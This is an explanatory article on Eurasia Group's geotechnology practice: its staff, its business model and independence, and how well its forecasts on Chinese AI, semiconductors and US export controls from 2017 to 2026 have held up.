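# Eurasia Group's geotechnology practice and its analysis of AI policy

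## What the practice is, who has worked in it and what it publishes

Eurasia Group is a political risk consultancy in New York. It forecasts how decisions by governments and other political actors will affect companies and investors. Ian Bremmer, who is still its president, founded it in 1998 to bring political science to investors and company executives.

The geotechnology practice is the Eurasia Group team that covers technology. "Geotechnology", which the firm often spells "geo-technology", is its word for how technology and international politics affect each other. The practice follows China's AI ambitions, the trade in advanced chips and government rules for AI. Most of its work goes privately to paying clients, so outsiders can judge it only by published reports, papers written with partners and comments in the press.

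### What clients pay for

An investment fund might own shares in an American maker of chip equipment that earns much of its revenue from Chinese factories. That revenue depends on export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The fund cannot tell from the company's accounts whether Washington will tighten those rules, how broadly they will apply, or whether Beijing will retaliate. A political risk analyst offers a view on these questions and on how each outcome would affect the company's sales.

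Eurasia Group mainly sells its analysts' time. Its *Political risk advisory* promises clients "unfettered access" to analysts, in meetings and by video, phone, email or a secure portal. Clients also get daily research, regular conference calls, executive workshops and briefings on a country or a sector.

According to StratML's *About the Eurasia Group*, a copy of the firm's website text dated 19 February 2022, the firm has also offered a political risk index, a daily note that reached investors before the New York market opened, and consulting projects on whether politics could upset a foreign acquisition. Eurasia Group also had a standing arrangement with the investment firm Nikko Asset Management to build political risk into Nikko's investment decisions, and another with the accounting firm KPMG.

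Eurasia Group's *Who We Are* describes the firm's customers as investors and business decision-makers. Staff biographies give more detail about the geotechnology practice's clients. Paul Triolo, who founded the practice, worked there with pension funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Paul Triolo*. Dev Saxena, a director, worked with multinational technology companies and global asset managers. The firm also supports government professionals, according to Chambers' *Political Risk*, a ranking of consultancies. Chambers places Eurasia Group in the second band worldwide, while the firm calls itself the world leader in its field.

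Eurasia Group's *Geotechnology*, the practice's own page, has seven areas of focus: artificial intelligence, telecommunications, technology sovereignty (a state's control over the technology it depends on), technology supply chains, "frontier innovation", regulation around the world, and multilateral governance. Below them come four issues on which the team studies the effect of politics:

- technology competition between the US and China
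- global regimes for governing AI
- AI and energy
- AI and the labour market

Three of the four are about AI, which was a smaller part of the practice's work at the start. A biography of Triolo in the online magazine ChinaFile, last updated in July 2018, describes the practice as working on cybersecurity, internet governance and telecoms regulation, and lists AI among "emerging areas" with blockchain and financial technology.

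### From Triolo to Lu

In 2018 ChinaFile called the practice the firm's newest, and Triolo was still assembling the team. He had spent more than 25 years in the US government, mostly analysing China's rise as a scientific and cyber power, and had led the drafting of several national intelligence-style estimates on Chinese technology policy. Before that he worked as an engineer at a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. Few consultants could read both a Chinese planning document and a chip specification, and the practice's early interest in Chinese AI and semiconductors closely fits its founder's career.

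Triolo also held posts elsewhere while he ran the practice. He was a non-resident fellow at New America, a Washington think tank, and, according to the Paulson Institute's *Paul Triolo*, advised that institute's MacroPolo team on Chinese AI and semiconductors. It is therefore worth checking which organization he was writing for in his articles from those years.

His deputy was Kevin Allison, a former *Financial Times* correspondent who had also written columns for Reuters and worked in equity sales at UBS. According to *Kevin Allison*, a biography on the website of the chip industry trade association SEMI, he works from Berlin on 5G networks, AI, misinformation and cyber threats.

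Paul Triolo and Kevin Allison both moved to a competitor, Albright Stonebridge Group. Its press release of 31 January 2022, *Welcoming Xiaoqing Boynton, Paul Triolo, and Kevin Allison*, announced Triolo as senior vice president for China and technology policy lead, and Allison as vice president for Europe, Eurasia and technology policy. Triolo has since become a partner there, according to DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*. He remains one of the most quoted commentators on Chinese technology, but his comments since early 2022 are not part of the practice's work.

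Their departure left only two people listed under geo-technology: Xiaomeng Lu, a director, and Alexis Serfaty, a senior analyst, according to the staff list that StratML copied three weeks after the announcement. The list includes a head for Africa, for China and Northeast Asia, and for several other teams, but none for geo-technology.

Lu now oversees the research agenda, according to Eurasia Group. She previously led the China practice at Access Partnership, a consulting firm, where she helped American financial and cloud companies enter the Chinese market during the trade war. Before that, she was a global policy director at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body for technology companies.

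It is unclear whether anyone holds the title of practice head in late 2026. The practice's web page names nobody, and an April 2026 version of Eurasia Group's *Speaking Engagements* includes the heads of the geoeconomics, Southeast Asia, Africa and sustainability practices but no one from geotechnology. Lu is the closest to a public leader, but the firm's description of her job covers the research, not managing the team.

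Most of the firm's staff profiles are undated, so they show who has worked on technology there more reliably than who does now. Saxena joined Eurasia Group from the Boston Consulting Group, and before that advised Canada's finance and innovation ministers on subjects including AI. Heather West advises Eurasia Group clients on AI, cybersecurity and data regulation from Washington. She previously spent twenty years in technology policy, including in senior posts at Google, Meta, Mozilla, Cloudflare and the law firm Venable.

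The EU specialist is Nick Reiners, who is based in Brussels. He came to Eurasia Group after six years with the British government. From 2018 to 2021 he was a diplomat at the UK's mission to the EU, where he negotiated on the 2019 copyright reforms and later on the post-Brexit trade deal. For the first two years of that posting, he attended the kind of Council meetings whose results he later forecast for clients. In March 2021 the firm also appointed Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament until 2019, as senior adviser on technology (Eurasia Group, 2021). In that role she worked mainly for public-sector and non-profit clients.

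Scott Bade, whose Eurasia Group profile was online in October 2026, covers US technology and industrial policy and the politics of Silicon Valley. Scott Young, another senior analyst, advises clients on data rules and supply chains and helps lead a working group on critical minerals. Some of the jobs are closer to sales than to research. Erik Fish, a director with more than 15 years in Silicon Valley, works with companies to develop new advisory and consulting projects. George Coe, who co-founded the rival risk consultancy PRISM, advises chief executives and boards for Eurasia Group on technology, AI and supply chains.

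### Four kinds of output

Most of the business is private client work, and people who aren't clients can check almost none of it. They cannot see, for example, what probability the practice gave to a new export rule, when it did so, or how often it revised the estimate.

In *How AI is changing our economy*, a podcast episode that the firm's media company, GZERO Media, produced with the bank Citi when ChatGPT was still new, Saxena said that clients were asking about generative AI almost every day. He described how the practice classified the risks for a company considering it. Operational risks came from chatbots that invent answers, so someone had to check their output. Legal risks came from copyright cases then before US courts. The burden lay on the models' developers, but Saxena thought companies that only used a model might also become liable. Reputational risks arose when a company put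 its own brand on a chatbot that might produce racist or sexist text.

This advice is sensible and quite concrete, but very hard to score, because a warning that companies "potentially could be liable" would be correct whatever the courts decided. If the private notes are mostly of this kind, clients are buying a checklist and an expert to discuss it with, and forecasting accuracy matters less than the marketing suggests. If the notes instead put numbers and dates on events, the practice's record may be better or worse than its public work shows.

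Public reports are easier to examine because they have a date and a fixed text, so readers can compare their predictions with later events. The practice's 2020 report on semiconductors is one example. The annual Top Risks list, Eurasia Group's best-known publication, is the work of the whole firm, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well the technology team in particular forecasts. The firm also chooses which analysis to release, so public reports may not be representative. It may have kept some forecasts on the client portal because they looked shaky in draft and others because they were the most valuable.

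When the practice writes a paper with a partner, it is harder to tell whose view the paper expresses. Eurasia Group invites businesses to join it in commissioning research, and its *Thought Leadership* includes two titles on AI, *Trustworthy AI needs Trustworthy Data* and *The Geopolitics of AI*. The practice also wrote a white paper with Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese venture capital firm that invests in AI, and a paper with the accounting and consulting firm PwC. Readers can test the claims in such papers against events, but they usually cannot find out which partner drafted a given passage, what either side cut, or who paid. If a venture capital firm that invests in Chinese AI puts its name to an optimistic account of Chinese AI, the optimism may still be right, but it needs support from other sources.

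Press comments are the most plentiful source but the least detailed. Lu's profile links to comments in the *New York Times* on China's rare earth restrictions in October 2025, on CNBC about TikTok in January 2026 and Chinese AI chips that September, and on Al Jazeera about technology founders in November. The date and the speaker are certain. But a reporter may keep one sentence from a half-hour call, and that sentence is often an explanation of what has just happened rather than a prediction. If it is a prediction, the reporter may have left out the conditions the analyst attached to it. A single quotation is therefore weak evidence of what the practice believed, though several consistent ones over a few months are much better evidence.

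The podcast with Citi falls between these last two kinds. The host was a managing director at Eurasia Group, the other guest worked for Citi, and the podcast carried a disclosure that the analysts' opinions were their own and might differ from the bank's. Saxena spoke at length and in his own words, which a newspaper quotation rarely allows, but neither the host nor the other guest had much reason to challenge him.

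### The question of independence

The practice sells advice to companies that stand to gain or lose from the policies it forecasts. A chipmaker would like looser export controls, for example, and a company that builds AI models would like lighter rules. These interests can influence an analyst even if no client applies pressure, because an analyst who talks to such clients every day hears their arguments far more often than anyone else's.

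Several careers suggest that people move easily between predicting policy and trying to shape it. West held senior policy jobs at companies that AI and data laws regulate. Lu's profile credits her with advocacy campaigns at the Information Technology Industry Council that led to the suspension of "onerous regulatory regimes" and saved electronics manufacturers billions. "Onerous" is how a trade body talks about rules. Triolo and Allison left for a firm whose parent company offers to help clients "engage with governments and regulatory bodies".

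Bade wrote speeches for Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign and belonged to a foreign policy working group of the Biden-Harris campaign in 2020. He now forecasts US technology policy under a Republican administration. His work for Democrats could also bias his forecasts, or it could simply mean that he knows how campaigns turn into policy, which is knowledge clients pay for.

In 2021 Eurasia Group pledged to produce analysis "free of political bias and the influence of private interests". Its *Our Values* is a shorter version that lists independence, rigour, an "agenda-free point of view" and a promise to learn from mistakes. Readers cannot tell from these pledges which of the companies in a given report are also clients.

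The better defence is that clients such as hedge funds need accurate forecasts. A hedge fund that trades on a forecast loses money if the forecast is slanted to please somebody, and it can profit from strict export controls as easily as from loose ones if it sees them coming. The staff's backgrounds are also more varied than the list of technology companies suggests. Reiners negotiated for a government, Saxena helped to write innovation policy, and Schaake had pushed in Parliament for stricter export controls on surveillance technology.

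This defence is convincing for the private notes, where a client acts on the advice and can cancel the contract. It is much weaker for a paper written with a partner, which is useful as publicity whether or not its forecasts come true. Outsiders can read only the papers, but they can still check which way the public forecasts missed. A practice that favoured its technology clients would tend to predict, repeatedly, looser export controls and lighter AI rules than governments went on to adopt. If the errors went in both directions, the likely cause would be the ordinary difficulty of forecasting.

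## China's AI plan and the claim of a US-China duopoly, 2017 to 2019

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council promised heavy state investment in research, new university programmes, and laws and ethical norms for AI. It also admitted that China was far behind in the chips that AI systems run on. Over the next seven months Triolo, then head of the practice, published three assessments of China's prospects with different co-authors. Two were cautious, but the third, which the press reported on, made much bolder claims.

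### Triolo's essays for DigiChina

Contributors to DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese documents on digital policy, translated the whole of China's AI plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), published twelve days after the plan's release, gives three short interpretations of it. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared the plan to a Santa's list, with little on how to reach its goals except by spending money.

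Triolo wrote the second reading with Graham Webster of Yale Law School. They argued that officials and government scientists were unlikely to lead Chinese AI, because private companies held the data and could pay for the best people. They predicted that those companies would be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, "though it may not be a government plan that makes the difference".

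Triolo and Webster also doubted that any country could lead in AI as a whole. Many applications depend on data from one language, culture or place, so a company with the best language software in Chinese can't necessarily sell it in other languages. This limits the value of a huge home market. Triolo published this argument four months before he put his name to a paper that treated China's home-market data as decisive.

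The longer essay came out in February 2018. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, dismissed reports that China had overtaken the US as "unfounded". Triolo's co-author, Jimmy Goodrich, worked for the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body for chipmakers. In their view the government was riding a wave of private investment that had begun well before the plan, and China had three serious gaps:

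- **Basic research.** Chinese researchers lagged well behind leading American companies and universities in work on algorithms.
- **Talent.** Fewer than a dozen Chinese universities had advanced AI programmes, against many dozens in the US, and qualified teachers were scarce.
- **Chips.** China's big technology companies ran their AI on foreign chips. The one Chinese maker of graphics processors, the chips most used to train AI, that had money from the state chip fund was at least ten years behind.

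Triolo and Goodrich doubted that official targets would close these gaps. Beijing had announced similar national drives for the "internet of things" in 2008 and "big data" in 2013, and both seemed to have petered out.

### The white paper with Sinovation Ventures

On 6 December 2017, Eurasia Group and Sinovation Ventures published a white paper by Triolo and Kai-Fu Lee, Sinovation's founder and a former head of Google China.

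The first was that the size of the available datasets is "the most important source of competitive advantage in AI", as Quartz quoted Triolo and Lee. They wrote that it takes clever people to adjust an algorithm, but after that, whoever has the data first and has more of it wins. Axios' *New paper* (2017) quoted a blunter version, in which a very good scientist with "a ton of data" beats a "super scientist" with little.

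The second premise was that China has more data. GZERO Media (2017) reported that China had 3 times as many mobile phone users as the US, 10 times as many online food orders and 50 times the volume of mobile payments. Triolo and Lee thought other countries would find this advantage "insurmountable".

The third was that Beijing tends to carry out its plans. In 2010 it announced that China would lead the world in adopting high-speed rail, and by 2017 China had 60% of the world market. After a 2014 plan to promote entrepreneurship, the number of business incubators rose from 1,400 to 8,000. Triolo and Lee expected "a similar trajectory" for AI.

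They concluded that a US-China duopoly in AI "has already arrived", and that China would soon match the US and might pass it.

Triolo and Lee also wrote in the paper that China trailed in engineering talent and in the hardware for robots and self-driving cars, and they put Chinese self-driving technology two years behind. But Lee had a financial interest in the paper's conclusion, since Sinovation manages US$2 billion and invests in Chinese technology companies, according to the Milken Institute's *Dr. Kai-Fu Lee*.

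Lee was not simply the optimist and Triolo the doubter, though. Triolo and Goodrich thanked Lee for "inspiration" and for comments on their draft. Twelve weeks after the white paper called China's lead in data "insurmountable", they used the same word for the foreign lead in AI chips. If both judgements were right, the question was whether data or chips would matter more.

### How much consumer data mattered

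The white paper's 50-to-1 ratio is weak evidence of how much data companies could collect. It compares money spent by phone, and Americans mostly paid by card, which also leaves a digital record.

MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), from a research team that Triolo advised, divided a data advantage into five parts. China led in depth, because phone apps recorded more of each user's daily life, and in access to data from public spaces. The US led in quality and diversity. Quantity was mixed. Chinese companies could grow faster at home, but WeChat had 1.1 billion users and Facebook, with its global reach, had 2.3 billion. The article ended by warning that advanced chips and research talent would matter more if AI came to need less user data.

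A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns mainly by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, and training one takes a great deal of computing power. Consumer data, such as records of lunches and bicycle trips, is of little use for this. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. If consumer data had been decisive, a Chinese company should have released such a system first.

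China's recovery is also hard to explain by consumer data. DeepSeek, whose R1 model put China back at the frontier in early 2025, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and had no shopping or payments app to supply data. The best supporting example for the white paper is Meituan, a food-delivery company with the kind of data Triolo and Lee had in mind. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Meituan released a language model in June 2026 that was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of the month. But Gul stresses that Meituan trained the model entirely on Chinese chips, and gives no indication that food-order data helped.

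The premise was more accurate for the AI of its time. Chinese companies came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, where large collections of face images were an advantage, but many of those images came from police cameras rather than from consumer apps.

User data may also be regaining some importance, though not in a way that favours China. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, attributes part of the American lead to data from people around the world who use AI products for real work. This is one commentator's opinion, but it fits the first premise and contradicts the second.

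### Whether Beijing carries out its plans

High-speed rail was a favourable example. The state knew what it wanted to build, engineers elsewhere had already built it, and the government could order the trains and lay the track itself. In 2017 nobody knew which kind of AI would matter most, and private companies were doing most of the work. The incubator figures are even weaker evidence, because they count buildings and programmes, not successful businesses.

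Singer and Sheehan credit the AI plan with mobilising ministries, local governments and companies, and with steering existing state venture capital funds towards AI. China's share of worldwide equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Some of that rise came before the plan, since Triolo and Goodrich dated the surge in deals to early 2017.

The government was much less successful at picking winners under the plan. In late 2017 it named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek as its AI "National Team", and assigned Baidu to self-driving cars and Tencent to medical imaging. The 2025 breakthrough came from DeepSeek, a company that did not exist in 2017. Singer and Sheehan write that the breakthrough seemed to surprise China's own leaders.

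The white paper also listed a lack of bureaucratic obstacles among China's strengths. From 2020 the Chinese government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, stopped the stock market listing of its financial affiliate Ant, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The third premise left out the state's power to hold an industry back as well as push it forward.

The 2030 deadline has not passed, but the slogan has changed. Current policy centres on "AI+", a drive to use AI in every sector of the economy. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces AI+ to a 2024 government report and the recommendations for the new five-year plan.

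### Self-driving cars

In July 2019, the practice examined another set of official targets in *Chinese AV Ambitions at Risk Amid Trade War*. The paper is on the firm's website but is marked confidential and for the client's internal use, so it gives a rare view of what clients received.

The Chinese government wanted "smart vehicles" to make up half of new car sales by 2020. By 2025, it wanted 15% of sales to be highly automated cars, which can drive without the driver intervening. The analysts thought China's main planning agency probably overstated what the country could do. They also pointed out that "smart vehicle" covered any car with advanced electronics, which made it easier for Beijing to declare success.

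They cited Baidu, the government's chosen leader in self-driving cars, which had driven nearly 2,000 miles in California tests between October 2016 and November 2017. A human had to take over 48 times, or about once every 41 miles. They put American companies up to three years ahead, a larger gap than the two years in the white paper. Road projects in Wuhan and in the new city of Xiong'an seemed to be driven more by politics than by commercial demand.

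These doubts were sound. The 2020 target was defined so loosely that it is nearly impossible to score. The 2025 target was firmer, and China missed it by a wide margin. The target implied sales of about four million highly automated cars a year, but the cars that drove themselves in China in 2025 were robotaxis, in fleets that numbered in the thousands.

The report was less accurate in its main warning, that American action against Huawei, the network equipment maker, would delay China's 5G networks and the self-driving cars that were supposed to depend on them. Washington kept up the pressure, but Chinese carriers still built 5G nationwide. Self-driving cars did arrive late, but because the technology was hard to develop.

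The client report is more sceptical and more useful than the white paper. But it expresses its doubts with words such as "probably" and "may" instead of numerical probabilities, so even clients could not have scored its accuracy precisely.

### The duopoly in 2026

By some measures China has almost caught up with the US in AI. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford University estimate of 2.7% for the gap between the two countries' best models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

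The gap looks larger when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. When the best models all answer most of a test's questions correctly, a lead of several months may amount to only a few percentage points. The time lag is the better guide to who is ahead, and it may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months in late November.

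China does lead in some areas. Its open models, which anyone can download and adapt, appear to be pulling ahead of American ones in use, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. China also has far more companies that can build competitive models. Gul counts dozens, while the contest at the top is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The white paper's central claim of a US-China duopoly looks broadly right in 2026, since a duopoly does not require two equal rivals. The US and China matter most in advanced AI, and no third country has a comparable group of companies. But it was premature to say in 2017 that the duopoly had "already arrived". China's strong AI applications ran on foreign chips at the time, and five years later ChatGPT caught Chinese companies unprepared. The forecast that China would soon catch up with the US, and perhaps overtake it, has not come true at the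 frontier after nine years.

Lee's position has also shifted. In October 2025 he told a conference in San Francisco that the US would keep its lead in advanced research and in selling AI to businesses, while China would lead in consumer applications and robots, according to VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*. This is close to the view of Triolo and Webster, who doubted in August 2017 that one country could lead in everything.

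The white paper's biggest mistake was about which resource would be decisive. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts planned spending by the four largest American cloud companies at $650 billion in a single year, and concludes that the US would have the decisive advantage if computing power alone determined the outcome. An investor who followed the white paper in 2017 would have looked for the companies with the most users. The February 2018 essay was the better guide because it discussed chips at length.

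## Advanced chips and export controls, 2020 to 2026

Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of Semiconductors* (September 2020), by Triolo and Allison, focused on chips as the 2017 white paper had focused on data. It is the easiest of the practice's public reports to test because it names companies and makes several specific forecasts. Triolo and Allison argued that China's technology industry depended on a few foreign factories, and that the US government had learned how to exploit this.

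### Why so few companies make advanced chips

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a more advanced chip, with more circuits in the same area. Triolo and Allison counted the companies working at each node at the end of 2019:

| Process node | All companies | US | China | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
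| 180 nm | 94 | 24 | 19 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 65 nm | 36 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 32/28 nm | 20 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 16/14 nm | 11 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10/7 nm | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom rows include companies that only had plans. In 2020, just two companies, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, were making 7 nm chips in volume.

The main cause was cost. Each new node needs new machines and more research, and a company has to earn that money back from its customers. Yearly spending on research and equipment by American chip companies rose from $40 billion in 2007 to $72 billion in 2019. Companies without enough large customers stopped pursuing new nodes, including GlobalFoundries, which abandoned 7 nm in 2018.

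China had many chip companies, but almost all of them worked at older nodes. Its national and regional funds had earmarked more than $200 billion for chips. Yet Triolo and Allison put SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, three to five years behind TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Money alone could not close the gap because of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, and the older machines use light of 193 nm. Engineers can print finer lines with them by exposing the same layer several times, but at 7 nm it becomes hard to produce enough working chips to make a profit.

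Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm instead. The machine drops microscopic beads of tin into a vacuum and hits them with powerful lasers. The tin turns into plasma and gives off the light, which a series of mirrors directs onto the silicon.

Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, for more than $140 million each, and highly trained engineers spend months installing and tuning them. They also contain a good deal of American technology, which gave the US government grounds to control their sale. By early 2020 the press was reporting that the US had urged the Dutch government to stop ASML from delivering one to SMIC.

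### How Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive US technology only under licence. Huawei's suppliers found many ways around this. TSMC, for example, kept making chips for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm.

On 15 May 2020 the department issued a foreign direct product rule against HiSilicon. Such rules extend US export controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. TSMC now needed a US licence to ship HiSilicon's chips from Taiwan, and the department would normally refuse one. According to Triolo and Allison, TSMC stopped taking HiSilicon's orders that month, although HiSilicon had brought in 14% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter. American customers brought in about 60%, so TSMC had a strong reason to obey.

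Huawei could still have bought phone chips from two other designers, MediaTek and Unisoc, but TSMC manufactured those too. In August the department widened the rule to cover almost any electronic part made with US technology if Huawei was involved in the purchase.

Triolo and Allison thought the rule was more important than the Entity List decision and had "the potential to cripple" Huawei. They were right about its importance, because Washington has relied on the same kind of rule ever since. But Huawei survived, and by September 2026 it led China's chip developers, according to AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

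### Testing the 2020 forecasts

The boldest forecast was that Chinese companies were unlikely to join the top tier of chip manufacturers "over the next decade", meaning by 2030. In its press summary, the firm instead wrote "the foreseeable future", which gives no date for checking the forecast.

The first serious challenge came in August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. Many people in Washington had thought this impossible without EUV. Triolo and Allison had been more careful, reporting SMIC's claim that it could reach 7 nm with its existing machines and writing that this would be a major breakthrough but would still leave SMIC behind. They were right, since DW compares the 7 nm chips in Huawei's later phones to those TSMC released in 2018, which means SMIC was still about five years behind when the Mate 60 Pro came out.

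The forecast was somewhat imprecise, though. Triolo and Allison wrote that SMIC might have no route to nodes "below 7-10 nm". Events in 2023 would have badly surprised a reader who took the limit to be 10 nm, but not one who took it to be 7 nm.

With four years left, the forecast looks likely to hold for processors. Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies told DW that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up. The forecast is less likely to hold for memory chips, which don't require the most advanced lithography.

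Triolo and Allison also expected Washington to go beyond Huawei, and named SMIC and the two main Chinese memory makers, Yangtze Memory (YMTC) and Changxin (CXMT), as possible additions to the Entity List. The Commerce Department added SMIC three months later. In October 2022 it restricted equipment for advanced memory production, which affected both memory makers, and in December 2022 it added YMTC to the list.

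This was a good forecast, although "could include" is weak wording. The practice also underestimated the scale. The US has added more than a thousand Chinese companies to the list since 2022, according to *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay Triolo wrote in early 2026, long after he had left the firm.

On subsidies, they predicted that support for American chip factories would outlast the November 2020 election and that Joe Biden would "almost certainly" continue it, which he did. They were less accurate about the size and timing. They described a package of up to $10 billion that Congress might pass by the end of September 2020. Congress took until 2022, and the CHIPS+ Act then offered $52 billion, according to GZERO Media's *Will a “silicon shield” help protect Taiwan?*.

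The report's best-known phrase describes "red" and "blue" supply chains, one making products for China and the other for the US. Triolo and Allison expected US pressure to speed up this split, but thought that shortages of money, people and technology would prevent two completely separate systems.

Both governments have since acted to separate their chip supply chains. The Chinese government ordered new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, according to *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Chinese developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips and on Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, until Washington acted against both in November 2026.

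The split is still far from complete. If Chinese companies were still renting and smuggling American chips in 2026, they were not working in a separate red system. It is too early to say whether the November measures will force them into one, and the 2020 report gives no threshold for when the supply chains count as divided.

Near the end of the report, Triolo and Allison wrote that they expected China to build systems from less advanced chips that would be "good enough" for some uses. This prediction has held up better than most of the report. Huawei now builds such systems as computing clusters, which use many chips to make up for the weakness of each one. In September 2026 it announced the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, a year after the previous model, and it plans new Ascend AI chips for 2028 and 2029.

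Alibaba announced its own chip, the Zhenwu V900, five days later. Chan (2026), in *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans*, reported that Alibaba's chief executive called it the "most powerful AI chip in China today", with three times the performance of its predecessor. The claim is the company's own, and it compares the V900 only with other chips in China.

Meituan trained a leading language model entirely on Chinese chips, so the "good enough" approach has gone further than "some applications" suggests. But analysts told AP in September that Chinese companies still often rely on American chips to train their models, which also supports the 2020 forecast that China would remain dependent on foreign chips.

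Triolo and Allison's clearest failure was in predicting how China would retaliate. They expected limited action against Western technology companies and listed other options, such as taking over TSMC's factories in China, stealing designs and hiring away engineers, but they left out minerals. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which car makers and arms manufacturers need. It announced much wider limits that October.

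China's October limits were strong enough to make Washington bargain. Under a truce of 30 October 2025, China suspended the limits for a year and the US suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The two governments extended the truce in September 2026. A client who planned only for the risks in the 2020 report would have prepared for problems at TSMC's factory in Nanjing but not for restrictions on magnets.

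### Lu on Taiwan and the 2025 chip rule

After Triolo and Allison left, Xiaomeng Lu became the practice's main public voice on chips. In the GZERO Media interview after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, Lu explained why Taiwan's chip industry might discourage a Chinese invasion, an idea observers call the "silicon shield".

She argued that China could capture the factories but not keep them working. TSMC made more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, but it depended on a constant supply of designs, chemicals and equipment from abroad. Even if China won quickly and with almost no bloodshed, sanctions would probably cut off much of that supply. Many of the factories are also where Chinese troops would be likely to land, and Taiwan might destroy them itself, perhaps with American help.

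Lu found some support in Beijing's behavior. China's sanctions after the visit included a ban on sand exports for Taiwan's chip industry, which doesn't use Chinese natural sand. Taiwanese chipmakers use high-purity quartz, mostly from the US, so the ban let Beijing look angry without hurting TSMC.

She did not treat the shield as a guarantee. She said Hong Kong had shown that China would damage a successful economy to reach an old political goal. That caution is wise, because the absence of an invasion since 2022 is only weak evidence that the shield works. Beijing has many other reasons not to attack, including the risk of war with the US.

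The 2020 report had also raised a problem that Lu did not mention in the interview. The shield works only if China has something to lose, and China has less to lose with every American rule that stops TSMC from supplying Chinese companies. Triolo and Allison had called TSMC's trade with these companies "ballast" in the relationship between China and Taiwan. If they were right, tighter export controls weaken the shield.

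Lu next commented in detail on a rule that the Biden administration announced in its last week, on 13 January 2025, to govern the spread of AI chips worldwide. The rule had three tiers (GZERO Media, 2025). Companies from the US and 18 close allies could buy the chips freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy them. All other countries, including Mexico, Switzerland and Israel, faced a yearly cap unless they had special permission.

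Lu objected to the middle tier. Data centres in more than 100 countries would have to go through "an onerous process" to get licences, even if an American cloud company owned them. She thought many countries would respond by buying fewer American products, and that the rule would hurt US companies just as Chinese competition was growing. She said DeepSeek had already shown that it was "possible to build a quality model with less advanced chips".

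Lu's criticism was never tested, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University had told the same reporter that Trump would "tweak" the rules, but Lu did not predict the withdrawal in the article.

Lu's view was very close to that of Nvidia and the chip industry's trade association, which both attacked the rule in the same article. The industry may well have been right, but Lu's quoted comments covered only the rule's drawbacks. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said the rule might also make it harder to smuggle chips into China.

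Later events made his point more important. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new rule on remote access, aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips in data centres abroad. In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Dent (2026) calls the new controls the most serious attempt so far to close such loopholes, though she thinks large ones remain. The withdrawn rule had tried to address the same problem, so it needed a replacement even though Lu was probably right that it was clumsy.

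### Whether the controls work

Triolo's 2026 essay, which represents his own view and not the practice's, makes the case that the controls have backfired.

The title refers to a promise by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, to keep a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence". Triolo argues that the yard became enormous because officials never settled what counted as advanced. In October 2022 they set the threshold for processors at 16/14 nm, when the leading companies were already producing at 7 and 5 nm.

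The limits on AI chips also kept changing. Nvidia designed a weaker chip to comply with the 2022 limits, but officials tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits, but officials blocked that chip too in April 2025. Trump later allowed sales of the H20, and in December 2025 he allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

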